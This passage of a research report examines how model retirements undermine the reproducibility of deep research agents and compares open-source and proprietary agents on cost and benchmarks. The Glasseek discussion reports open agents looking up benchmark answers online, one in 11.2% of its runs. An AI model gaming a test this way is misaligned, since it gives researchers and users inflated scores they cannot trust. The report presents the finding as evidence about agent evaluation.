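| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models | GPT-4o | Three months |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | First deep research agent in the API | 15 days |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days |
| Perplexity | None apparent | Sonar Reasoning | Unknown |

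In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code. (The company's current coding agent has the same name.) Many published papers had used Codex, and researchers protested, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that the shutdown would make those papers impossible to reproduce. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available through its researcher access programme. This kept some studies reproducible, but researchers had to apply, and the company decided whom to admit and for how long.

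### Why companies retire models

Anthropic says it withdraws models because it needs capacity for new ones. Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to Gemini 2.5. OpenAI said its 2026 shutdowns would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user objected that the shutdowns would achieve "the exact opposite". Most complaints in the thread concern products and customised models that people had spent a long time adjusting, so they are not evidence about academic work.

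Capacity is the more convincing reason for retiring models, since every model in service needs hardware that a newer one could use. Researchers could still be given occasional access, and they could often manage with a few scheduled days a year. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models available again one day. Doing so would restore an old agent's backbone model, but rebuilding the agent would also require its harness and a similar search engine.

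### Old names and new models

A December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as turning a model off completely. Google has since retired several models by keeping their names and redirecting requests to newer models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It released Gemini 4 Argon, then its most capable model, on 13 October and will redirect requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after its release.

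Redirection keeps business software working, but for an experiment it is worse than an error, because a study that spans the changeover can mix two models under one name. According to Releasebot, Carbon can use more thinking tokens than Argon on complex tasks, so the change could alter a study's results and raise its bill.

Companies also withdraw settings that researchers rely on. Many studies set the temperature to zero to reduce random variation. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed its own from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. On older versions, recent Claude models accept only the default value. A second team may therefore be unable to follow a published method exactly on a newer model.

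Google documented one change to a harness unusually well. Its Antigravity agent, which can browse the web and write and run code, used to edit a file by rewriting all of it. The September 2026 version replaces selected lines and has new tools for finding files and searching their contents. Google shut down the previous version 18 days after releasing this one. A team that noticed a change in performance would know which changes to investigate, but after the shutdown it could no longer run both versions to compare them.

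### Open code that calls a closed model

Allabadi and colleagues' open-source agent, ODR+, shows how little public code helps when the model is proprietary. Anyone can download the code, but it calls GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API to split up questions, extract facts from pages and write answers. The team's BrowseComp grading program calls GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down its remaining snapshots of both models on 14 January 2027. After that, an unmodified copy of ODR+ will fail at its first step, and a team that gets it working with another model will also need another model for grading.

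Of the proprietary agents in the same study, Anthropic's ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which the company retired from its API on 15 June 2026, and Google's ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By mid-January, nobody will be able to repeat the comparison with the original models through the companies' main developer APIs.

Replacing GPT-4o mini in the code is easy, and OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna. The result would describe a new agent, though, and its score might rise because the model is better, even if the harness contributes nothing. Until 14 January, a team could run ODR+ on the same 60 questions, first with GPT-4o mini and then with an open-weight model. This would link the published score to a version that others could keep running, and it should cost little because GPT-4o mini is cheap.

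Even a study with a frozen corpus can become impossible to rerun when its models are withdrawn. Ye and colleagues' forecasting benchmark works offline on stored data. Its most striking result was that GPT-5 nano beat Claude Opus 4.5 when both had few steps but lost when they had more. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 nano on 11 December 2026, and Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the comparison through the two companies' own APIs.

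### A comparison with no version to return to

A study can also be hard to reproduce because the researchers did not record which version of an agent they used. Yang and colleagues compared their paper-finding tool, Idea2Prior, with the deep research websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, but did not note the model versions or subscription plans. ChatGPT's memory may also have been on. Even if both companies still offered every old model, another team would not know which ones to request.

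Each system had to find a known paper for each of 30 queries and could return up to five candidates per query. Yang and colleagues report 16 successes for Idea2Prior, 13 for ChatGPT and 11 for Gemini. One of ChatGPT's 13 was credited under an earlier counting convention and does not correspond to a paper it returned, so its observed total is 12. Idea2Prior found five of the ten easiest targets before the team replaced runs that had failed for technical reasons, and nine afterwards. Counting only its first attempts on those ten queries lowers Idea2Prior's total to 12, the same as ChatGPT's observed total.

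A tie could mean that Idea2Prior is as good as ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT was running a weaker model or drawing on irrelevant earlier conversations. Readers cannot tell which from the published record. The record is also incomplete for Idea2Prior, because the logs list the model the team requested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, without independent confirmation of which model answered.

The study is unusually open about these faults, and its saved outputs let outsiders recalculate the totals. Checking whether a list contains a particular paper doesn't require an LLM judge, so this part of the result will remain checkable even if the companies retire their models.

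### What saved reports and traces can rescue

Saved reports are more useful to later researchers when people have graded some of them. In DRBench Pro, two annotators independently labelled 3,695 pairs of a report and an item of knowledge it should contain, and a third settled disagreements. If the team shares the reports and labels, other researchers can test a new judge model against the labels before using it in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They can also check citations and look for errors that the original grading missed.

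Huang and colleagues had complete traces for the seven models they ran in their own harness, so they could count each model's searches and the pages it opened. The models made similar numbers of searches, about 10 to 12 per request, but opened anywhere from 9 to 30 pages. A finished report from o3 Deep Research does not include these counts.

Some questions require a new run of the agent, even when its earlier reports and traces are available. Longer reports have more room to cover the expected facts, so Huang and colleagues reran the same seven models on 24 requests with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%, while the score of the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, rose slightly. The o3 reports averaged about 5,300 words, and nobody can now find out how that agent would have scored with the same target.

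Other teams' earlier tests can partly make up for this. Huang and colleagues list six benchmarks in which a version of OpenAI's agent beat Perplexity's on at least one relevant measure, as it did in their own. Perplexity's agent did better on another benchmark, Super Research, and on a second measure in one of the six. The versions and methods differ, so these results cannot confirm the 49.5%, but they make it less likely that OpenAI's lead over Perplexity was due to chance in one run.

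### How common the damage is

Individual cases cannot show how many studies model retirement has damaged. The o3 shutdown is easy to reconstruct because Huang and colleagues published the dates when they collected their reports. Many papers don't identify the exact version they used, so readers cannot tell whether it still exists. The closest thing to a count comes from Angermeir and colleagues, who found that three of the 13 papers that looked complete but would not run had used retired models.

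A shutdown also matters only when somebody wants to run the experiment again. The shutdown of o3 Deep Research removed one of the 16 agents in DRBench Pro but left the benchmark's questions, scoring method and frozen copy of Wikipedia intact. A shutdown does much more damage to a paper whose main claim is about the performance of one proprietary agent. Measuring that damage would require a large sample of such papers, with the agent version, data collection date and shutdown date for each, and the number of other teams that had tried to repeat the work.

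## Why open-source research agents were built and how they work

The first open-source copies of OpenAI's deep research were probably a response to its price, since OpenAI charged $200 a month for access and allowed only 100 queries. Researchers who download an open-source agent and an open-weight model can also keep using both, whereas a company can shut down a proprietary agent. This benefit does not explain the first copies, however, because they appeared 17 months before OpenAI shut down o3 Deep Research.

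### Whether price was the cause

OpenAI launched its agent on 2 February 2025. Xiao (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Implementing DeepSearch/DeepResearch*, says his company, Jina AI, released an open-source alternative called node-DeepResearch the same day. Buntz (2025), in *Within hours, open source AI developer releases tool*, checked the project's public code history and found that Xiao had set up the repository eight days before OpenAI's launch but did most of the work after it, adding the major features by early the next morning. On 4 February, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, announced an agent that its programmers had built in about 24 hours.

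The speed of these copies does not rule out price as a motive, because the price was public from the first day. Earlier projects are better evidence of other motives, since OpenAI's price cannot have caused them. An open-source agent called gpt-researcher was searching the web in 2023, long before Google and OpenAI launched their agents, according to *Agents Go Deep*. Stanford researchers released STORM, which writes long reports from web sources, in early 2024. Jina AI also built a report writer that year, but kept it private because the reports were mediocre and contained many invented claims.

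Hugging Face said in *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) that it built its agent because powerful language models were already freely available, but OpenAI "didn't disclose much about the agentic framework", or harness. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*, described a second aim, to make the technology freely available to developers. Running the agent still cost money because it worked best with OpenAI's o1, a paid model.

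### What later builders wanted

Cost is a clearer motive among people who train agents. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 5.76 million searches to produce example traces for training a model. These searches would have cost $5,760 through Serper, a commercial service that returns Google results, or $28,800 through its competitor SerpAPI. The team built its own search engine to avoid the fees and to produce data that others could reproduce, which is difficult with the live web because it keeps changing.

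Other builders wanted to see how an agent works. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) objects that most deep research systems are closed and that outsiders cannot see their intermediate steps. Access to such steps has already proved useful in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which examined the traces of five open agents and found that some had looked up benchmark answers online. One of them, Agents-A1, tried to open benchmark materials in 11.2% of its runs. Its score fell from 63.4% to 58.3% when the researchers blocked those sources.

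A third motive is the wish to train and modify agents. Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), an academic team in Shanghai, complain in *OpenSeeker* that companies such as Alibaba publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, which the team calls a "data moat". With only the weights, other researchers can run the agent but cannot retrain it with one thing changed to find out what made it good.

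There is less evidence that privacy was a motive. Hugging Face hoped that people could eventually run such an agent at home, completely locally. The question and the report would then stay on the user's own computer, but an outside search engine would still receive the queries.

Commercial rivalry is easier to see in companies' actions than in their writing. Jina AI's agent reads web pages with Jina Reader, removes duplicate queries with a Jina model and ranks pages with another, so every user is a potential customer. According to McConnon's *Deep research on a dime*, Alibaba's developers promoted their agent as faster and cheaper than others.

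Builders of open-source agents complain much more about hidden workings, missing data and fees for tools than about the $200 subscription. These complaints may understate the role of price, because researchers have to say what earlier work lacked, and secrecy is a stronger justification for a paper than a high subscription price. Price probably added to the demand for open agents, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason people built them.

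### First generation: a harness around a purchased model

The first open-source agents added new code to a language model that somebody else had trained. Xiao described OpenAI's agent as "just a search+read+reasoning in a while-loop", and his own version follows that description closely. It used Gemini Flash, one of Google's lighter models, and took 13 steps to answer the question "Who is bigger: Cohere, Jina AI, or Voyage?" Each step works as follows:

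1. The harness takes the next question from a queue, which at first holds only the user's question.
2. It sends the model that question, a diary of earlier steps, the facts collected so far and a list of permitted actions. The model picks one action.
3. If the model chooses to reflect, it lists facts it still needs, such as how many people Cohere employs. The harness puts these questions ahead of the original one. All the questions share one store of findings, so an answer to one is available to the rest.
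4. If the model chooses to search, the harness has the query rewritten, drops any that resemble earlier queries and sends the rest to a search engine.
5. If the model chooses to read, it picks from a list of pages that the harness has ranked by how often they turned up, where they sit on their website and how well they match the question.
6. If the model chooses to answer, the harness can reject the answer. It then bars the model from answering again at the next step, so that it has to do more research.

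The loop ends when the harness accepts an answer, or when the agent exceeds its token budget or its limit on failed attempts. This design produces short answers. In the documentation for Jina AI's *DeepResearch*, Xiao tells people who want long reports like OpenAI's to look elsewhere, so the fastest copy omitted much of what OpenAI's product offered.

Hugging Face's agent differs mainly in how the model expresses its actions. Most harnesses of the time required one structured request per step, but Hugging Face had the model write a short program, which could run many searches at once and save the results for later. The agent scored 55.15% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of searching, reading files and reasoning, compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's agent. When the team went back to structured requests, the score fell by about 22 points, to 33%.

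The model matters just as much. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared two models in the same harness on GAIA. The agent answered 57.6% of questions correctly with the proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32.7% with a small open-weight model that the researchers had trained. Much of a first-generation agent's ability therefore depends on a model whose owner can raise its price or retire it.

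Programmers still build agents this way because it is quick and gives them the best available models. *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that lets OpenAI's Codex write programs combining search, reading and ranking. On BrowseComp, Codex was faster, more accurate and used fewer tokens with the library than with its built-in search. Liu and colleagues hope to support transparent research, but the main model in their tests is closed.

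### Second generation: how DR Tulu learned to do research

Second-generation agents run on models their builders trained for research. DR Tulu-8B, first released in November 2025, is the best documented. Its builders come mainly from US universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, in two further stages.

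In the first stage, the small model learned by imitation. The team had GPT-5 work through a mix of real and synthetic questions, using search tools and writing out its reasoning. They threw away traces in the wrong format and, for questions with a known short answer, traces with a wrong answer. They then trained the model to reproduce the remaining 16,000 traces.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. This is hard to do for research reports because they have no single correct answer to check against. The *DR Tulu* team used about 9,000 questions and graded each report against a list of criteria. An LLM judge gave a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and the report's score was:

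Score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a list of criteria has two desirable features, each weighted 1, and one fault, weighted −1. A report that fully meets the first feature, half meets the second and avoids the fault scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The same report with the fault scores (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25.

The writer of a fixed list of criteria may not know enough about the subject, so the team searched the web for each question and had GPT-4.1 write the initial criteria from the results. The model may also learn to score well on a fixed list without writing better reports, so the team changed the criteria during training. At each step, the model wrote several reports on the same question, and GPT-4.1 compared them and proposed new criteria for strengths and faults that the list had missed. The training program then deleted any of these newer criteria on which every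 report got the same mark, since they could not separate good reports from bad ones, and kept those on which the marks varied most.

In one small experiment, the team trained the model on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its reports contained Python code. Someone writing criteria in advance would probably not have thought to forbid this. The changing criteria soon penalized it, and the code became less common.

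The changing criteria are the method's main novelty, but they account for little of the improvement. In a separate test, using only the initial criteria lowered the average score by at most two points, although the gap was widening as training went on. Averaged over four benchmarks that require long answers, the model DR Tulu was built on scored 31.9 with the team's search tools, 53.9 after training to imitate a proprietary model, and 65.6 after reinforcement learning, so imitation supplied about two thirds of the gain.

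### DR Tulu beside the proprietary agents

These scores come from the version of the paper published in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference.

| Agent | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |
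| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 46.3 | 57.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 67.3 | – | 75.3 | 42.3 | – |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

DR Tulu averaged 0.7 points higher than OpenAI's agent across four benchmarks but scored lower on three of them. Its lead comes entirely from ScholarQA, which tests summaries of scientific literature and gives credit for accurate citations. DR Tulu's training gave extra rewards for good citations, and one of its lead authors, Akari Asai, had also worked on ScholarQA. The result is impressive for such a small model, but it suggests that DR Tulu is about as good as OpenAI's agent on these tests rather than better.

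On a harder set of 47 expert questions about genetic diseases, the agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts that experts wanted than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu was competitive on the quality of its evidence.

The price of proprietary agents also limited the comparison. The team reused published scores for most of them because new runs would have cost a few hundred dollars per benchmark. It tested OpenAI's agent on only 100 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA, too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

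The difference in running costs is much larger than any difference in scores. On ScholarQA, a query cost about $0.0018 with DR Tulu and $1.80 with OpenAI's agent, which is close to what Huang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues paid. DR Tulu would cost more on general questions, because on ScholarQA it used a free search engine for scientific papers 90% of the time.

### Tongyi DeepResearch and the releases of 2026

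Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch came out shortly before DR Tulu. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run for its size. Before imitation and reinforcement learning, Alibaba added a stage that trained the model on many synthetic examples of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions. Alibaba did much of the training without the live web, which kept costs down. The finished model scored 43.4% on BrowseComp. It did less well on DR Tulu's benchmarks, partly because its training had focused on short answers and its reports had no citations.

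Alibaba kept its training data private, so academic teams had to make their own. Du and colleagues started from a web page, followed its links and wrote a question that required combining facts from several of the pages. They replaced names with vague descriptions so that a single search would not reveal the answer. They dropped a question if a strong model could answer it from memory, or if the model failed even when given the relevant facts. With only 11,700 examples and one training run, their agent reached 29.5% on BrowseComp. It beat Tongyi 48.4% to 46.7% on a Chinese version of the test.

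Li and colleagues focused on the search engine. They collected 15 million web pages and added 10,000 documents containing the evidence needed to answer their training questions. An open-weight model from OpenAI searched this fixed corpus and produced more than 97,000 traces. The team then trained a smaller model on the traces that ended in a correct answer. The smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, rose from 20.8% to 54.8%.

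The team controlled every change to this set-up, so they could test one part at a time. An agent that could only search answered 43.9% of the questions. Letting it open pages raised that to 56.4%, and letting it also look for a phrase within a page raised it to 62.2%. When the team removed the 10,000 evidence documents and trained the smaller model again, its score fell to 6.4%. The usefulness of a frozen corpus therefore depends on the documents in it. Li and colleagues found the evidence documents by searching for each question together with its answer, which nobody can do for a research question that is still open.

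Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the strongest of the fully open agents here. Their main advance was a better way to train the model for long searches. When the text of a search no longer fits in the model's memory, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary and continues. This cuts one run into several pieces, and the usual training method gives too much weight to short pieces and to runs with many pieces, so Pang and colleagues weighted each piece by its length. Reinforcement learning without summaries had lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 55.5% to 47.0%, while their method raised it to 61.6%.

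In Pang and colleagues' own results, Glasseeker beat GPT-5.2 on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three, although they write that their agent outperforms leading proprietary agents on almost all the benchmarks. OpenAI had also released much stronger models by then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger open-weight model, scored 83.4% on BrowseComp. Even so, the best BrowseComp score among these fully open agents roughly doubled in seven months.

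### Degrees of openness

Builders who call their systems "open-source" differ greatly in what they publish. Some research agents have no public code. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a catalogue of such systems, lists code for VSearcher and InfoSeeker but only papers for Memory Intelligence Agent and for Zhai and colleagues' study of random variation in agents.

| System | Harness code | Model weights | Training data | Search index | Paid services |
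|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's agent | Public | Closed (OpenAI's o1) | Closed | Live web | OpenAI's API |
| Cognitive Kernel-Pro | Public | Public | Recipe described | Live web | Google Search; GPT-4.1 for training |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Public, but not the training code | Public | Closed | Live web | Web search |
| DR Tulu | Public | Public | Public | Live web | Serper and Jina; GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 for training |
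| OpenResearcher | Public | Public | Public | Public | Serper, to build the index and for live tests |
| Glasseek | Public | Public | Public | Live web | Serper and Jina |

Fang and colleagues built Cognitive Kernel-Pro because they thought open agents relied too much on paid tools. For example, OWL, an open-source agent, used commercial services to read web pages and documents, and Whisper to transcribe speech. Its reported score on GAIA was 69.1%, but Fang and colleagues got 60.6% when they ran it without Whisper. Other differences in their set-up may also have contributed to the gap.

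Their own agent still relies on proprietary products. They exclude Google Search from their count of proprietary tools because they say every search agent needs a search engine, although they acknowledge that Google Search is not free. They used GPT-4.1 to produce their training traces and got their best results with Claude.

Once a team has published its training traces, others can use them even if the model that generated them is no longer available. DR Tulu also showed that the second stage could work without GPT-4.1. After 1,000 steps of training, the model had gained 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B as the judge, compared with 5.7 with OpenAI's models. Live search is harder to replace, and only OpenResearcher, of the six systems, comes with an index that others can keep.

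### What it costs to run one

A team that runs an open agent itself must pay for graphics processors, searches and staff time. A model with eight or nine billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes in its usual format, so it can just fit on a good consumer card. Tongyi's model takes up about 61 gigabytes and needs a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Experiments often use far more than the minimum. *CORE* (2026), a study of harnesses, ran Tongyi's model and another of similar size locally, using 16 such processors.

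Search is cheap by comparison. Li and colleagues' agent made an average of 34 searches per question, which would cost about 3 cents in total through Serper. Their own search engine had no fees, though their estimate of $0 leaves out the cost of the computers needed to build and run it.

The cost of staff time is the hardest to predict. Several people who tried Hugging Face's agent when it came out reported errors or asked for instructions, and its public demonstration failed when it sent 419,624 tokens to a model with a limit of 128,000.

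The table compares buying reports at $2.13 each, the price Huang and colleagues paid for OpenAI's agent, with running an open agent on a rented processor. It assumes the processor costs $2 an hour and produces 20 reports an hour, searches cost 3.4 cents per report, and setup takes 40 hours of work at $50 an hour. These figures are illustrative, and a team should replace them with its own.

| Reports | Buying | Running an open agent |
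|---|---|---|
| 60 | $128 | $2,008 |
| 1,266 (BrowseComp once) | $2,697 | $2,170 |
| 6,330 (BrowseComp five times) | $13,483 | $2,848 |

On these assumptions, running an open agent becomes cheaper than buying after about 1,000 reports. Buying is better for a small test, but a study with many repeat runs could save thousands of dollars by using an open agent. If set-up took 100 hours instead of 40, the break-even point would be about 2,500 reports.

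Teams can also pay another company to run an open-weight model. Huang and colleagues paid about a penny per report for DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the rented processor in the table costs 10 cents per report. A team that rents its own processor is mostly paying for control over the exact version of the model, which a hosting company could change. On 24 of their requests, Huang and colleagues also ran the same model in LangChain's open-source harness and let it search the live web. Its score rose by 11.7 points and passed that of o3 Deep Research, although 24 requests are too few to settle which agent is better.

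Training costs vary far more than running costs. Li and colleagues trained their model in about 64 processor-hours, which would cost $128 at the same $2 rate, not counting the work of producing the traces. DR Tulu's imitation stage took 136 processor-hours, or $272, but its reinforcement learning took 27,000, or $54,000, which is about 70 days on the 16 processors the team used. Almost any university group could afford to repeat the imitation stage with the published traces, but few could afford the reinforcement learning, even though its code and data are public.

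## Controlled comparisons of open and proprietary agents

Open agents are cheap to rerun, but findings about them apply to ChatGPT or Claude only if the open and proprietary agents behave alike. Comparing them is hard because each normally comes with its own search engine. If OpenAI's agent finds a fact that an open agent misses, its model may be better at research, or its search engine may have returned the right page.

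### How a frozen corpus separates the agent from its search engine

A frozen corpus solves this problem because every model searches the same stored documents with the same tool. Any differences in scores must then come from the models, their harnesses or chance.

Choosing the documents is the hard part. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a corpus for BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for replacements. To make the search difficult, the team also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the pages Google returned for them. The corpus has 100,195 documents and covers 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

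This method may slightly favour OpenAI's models. The team dropped 124 questions because o3 had not supplied usable evidence, so the remaining questions lean towards topics that an OpenAI model could research.

A frozen corpus also allows experiments that are impossible on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported an answer and left only the distractors. Any correct answer must then come from the model's training or a guess.

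*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a free search service for academics who don't want to build a corpus. It covers about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages from 2022, and more than 180 million from FineWeb, a collection from late 2024. An agent sends a query and gets a ranked list of pages, usually in under half a second. A second function returns the stored text of any page in either collection, so a later team can check a citation even if the live page has changed. FineWeb is open to anyone, but ClueWeb22 requires a signed research licence. Researchers can also install the whole system on their own computers.

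Ning and colleagues tested whether stored pages could adequately replace the live web. They ran five open-source systems on 1,000 questions, once with their usual commercial search and once with the stored pages. The main score was the share of key points that a report covered. The key points came from pages that people had clicked when they searched for the same question. GPT-Researcher scored 60.6% with commercial search and 64.7% with the stored pages, and the ranking of the five systems hardly changed. The clicked pages came from ClueWeb22, which probably helped the stored search.

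Even when search is free, researchers still have to pay for the models. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) used only 100 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions because of API costs and the time each run took.

### A wide gap in August 2025

Chen and colleagues tested each model with two search tools. One matched keywords, and the other used a language model to match meaning.

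| Model | Weights | Correct, keyword search | Correct, search by meaning | Searches per question, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | Closed | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 27 points, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B beat Claude Opus 4, a closed model.

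Qwen3-32B's main weakness was that it hardly searched, despite instructions to do so. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the supporting documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 93.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 10. A test on the live web could not have separated searching ability from reading ability in this way.

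### A narrower gap in 2026, on the same documents

The models in that table are now old. *CORE*, a November 2026 study by Qualcomm researchers, used the same 830 questions and two much larger collections. It tested the proprietary GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Tongyi DeepResearch's model. Each model ran in three harnesses with the same search index. The table of *CORE* results gives the scores from the Qualcomm team's own harness, where every model did best.

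| Documents | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi's model | GPT-5.4's lead over the better open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,195 web pages | 830 | 94.9% | 87.1% | 80.1% | 7.8 points |
| 6.1 million Wikipedia articles | 232 | 51.3% | 34.1% | 28.4% | 17.2 points |
| 553 million web documents | 57 | 68.4% | 35.1% | 45.6% | 22.8 points |

On the original corpus, the gap fell from 27 points to 8 in 15 months, partly because GPT-5.4 had little room left to improve. Qwen3.8-27B still made about two and a half times as many errors as GPT-5.4, but academics can realistically run it. Alibaba says it works on consumer hardware, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

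The gap was much wider on the larger collections. The questions also changed, so the number of documents may not be the only cause. With only 57 questions, the 22.8-point lead could plausibly be anything from 5 to 40 points. Chen and colleagues had found that enlarging their own corpus to nearly 10 million documents did not change their conclusions, but they tested this only on two open agents that scored about 10% or less. Their test therefore could not show whether strong closed models perform better on a large collection. The *CORE* results suggest that they do, and that a small corpus makes open models look closer to proprietary ones than they would be on the web.

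The choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. On the original corpus, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in Tongyi's harness, below Qwen3.8-27B's 87.1% in Qualcomm's. On the largest collection, however, neither open model reached GPT-5.4's lowest score of 50.9%, even with a better harness.

The *CORE* results are also evidence on whether findings from an open agent apply to a proprietary one. Across three models and three collections, the three harnesses ranked in the same order in eight of the nine model-collection pairs. A researcher who had tested only Tongyi's model would have correctly predicted which harness was best for GPT-5.4. The size of the benefit was much less predictable. On the original corpus, switching from the second-best harness to the best added 0.2 points for Tongyi's model, 3.5 for GPT-5.4 and 6.4 for Qwen3.8-27B.

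Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Searching by meaning improved the score of every model in their table. Letting a model open whole documents added 8.2 points for GPT-4.1 but only 1.3 for Qwen3-32B, which rarely used the option. Testing a change on an open agent can therefore show whether it is likely to help, but a weak agent may understate the size of the gain.

### How DRBench Pro grades a report

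BrowseComp questions have short answers, but most people use research agents to write reports. DRBench Pro grades reports by how much of a topic they cover. Huang and colleagues chose two Wikipedia articles in each of 24 subject areas. From each article, Claude Opus 4.8 followed links for three steps, selecting articles at each step, to build a tree of about 1,500 entries. Each of the 144 research requests covers ten main branches of a tree.

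Claude then wrote one criterion for every link in those branches, 44,102 in total. The request about roguelike video games, for example, asks how the genre began. One criterion requires the report to identify *Rogue*, from 1980, as the genre's forerunner and the source of its name. Another, one step further along the same branch, requires the report to state that characters in *Rogue* die permanently. The agent receives only the request. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the report meets each criterion, and partial answers count as failures.

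A simple count would treat a report that touches on every branch the same as one that explores a few in detail. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate two scores, working upwards from the ends of each branch. At the end of a branch, both scores are 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. At every other link, with "met" again worth 1 or 0:

Breadth = 0.6 × met + 0.4 × average breadth of the links below

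Depth = 0.25 × met + 0.75 × c × weighted average depth of the links below

Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth. The ten branches count equally towards a report's breadth, while its depth gives more weight to the best ones. In the depth score's weighted average, the best-covered link has twice the weight of the second best, which has twice the weight of the third. The factor c is 1 if the report meets the criterion for the link itself and 0.75 if it skips that step.

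Suppose *Rogue* had only two links below it, permanent death and a later game called *Hack*. A report that covers *Rogue* and permanent death but not *Hack* gets a breadth of 0.8 and a depth of 0.75 for that branch. If the report describes permanent death without explaining *Rogue*'s place in the genre, its breadth falls to 0.2 and its depth to 0.375.

These weights are a matter of judgement, but the scores they produce match expert opinion fairly well. Three experts rated six agents' reports on each of 12 requests. The rank correlation between their overall ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.75, compared with 0.51 for a simple count of criteria met.

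### The DRBench Pro results

Huang and colleagues tested 16 agents: three deep research products, six models using their provider's own web search, and seven models, mostly open-weight, in a local harness that searched a stored copy of Wikipedia. The table shows nine of them.

| Agent | Search | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Own web search | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% | 5,273 |
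| Grok 4.5 | Own web search | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | Deep research product | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Stored Wikipedia | 47.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Own web search | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Deep research product | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 8,987 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Stored Wikipedia | 42.6% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 1,477 |
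| Qwen3.8 Max | Own web search | 36.5% | 31.1% | 44.1% | 3,091 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Stored Wikipedia | 32.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 630 |

The best score in the local harness was 9 points below Claude Opus 5's and 1.5 points below o3 Deep Research's. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 144 requests from their original 720, an agent's score typically varied by about 0.9 points. Chance could therefore explain the gap with o3 but not the gap with Claude.

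The top performer in the local harness, Qwen3.8 Max, is open only in a limited sense. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, has published the weights of the underlying model, but the hosted version has extra features. The published model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which in the usual format would fill about 60 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far more than most academic groups have.

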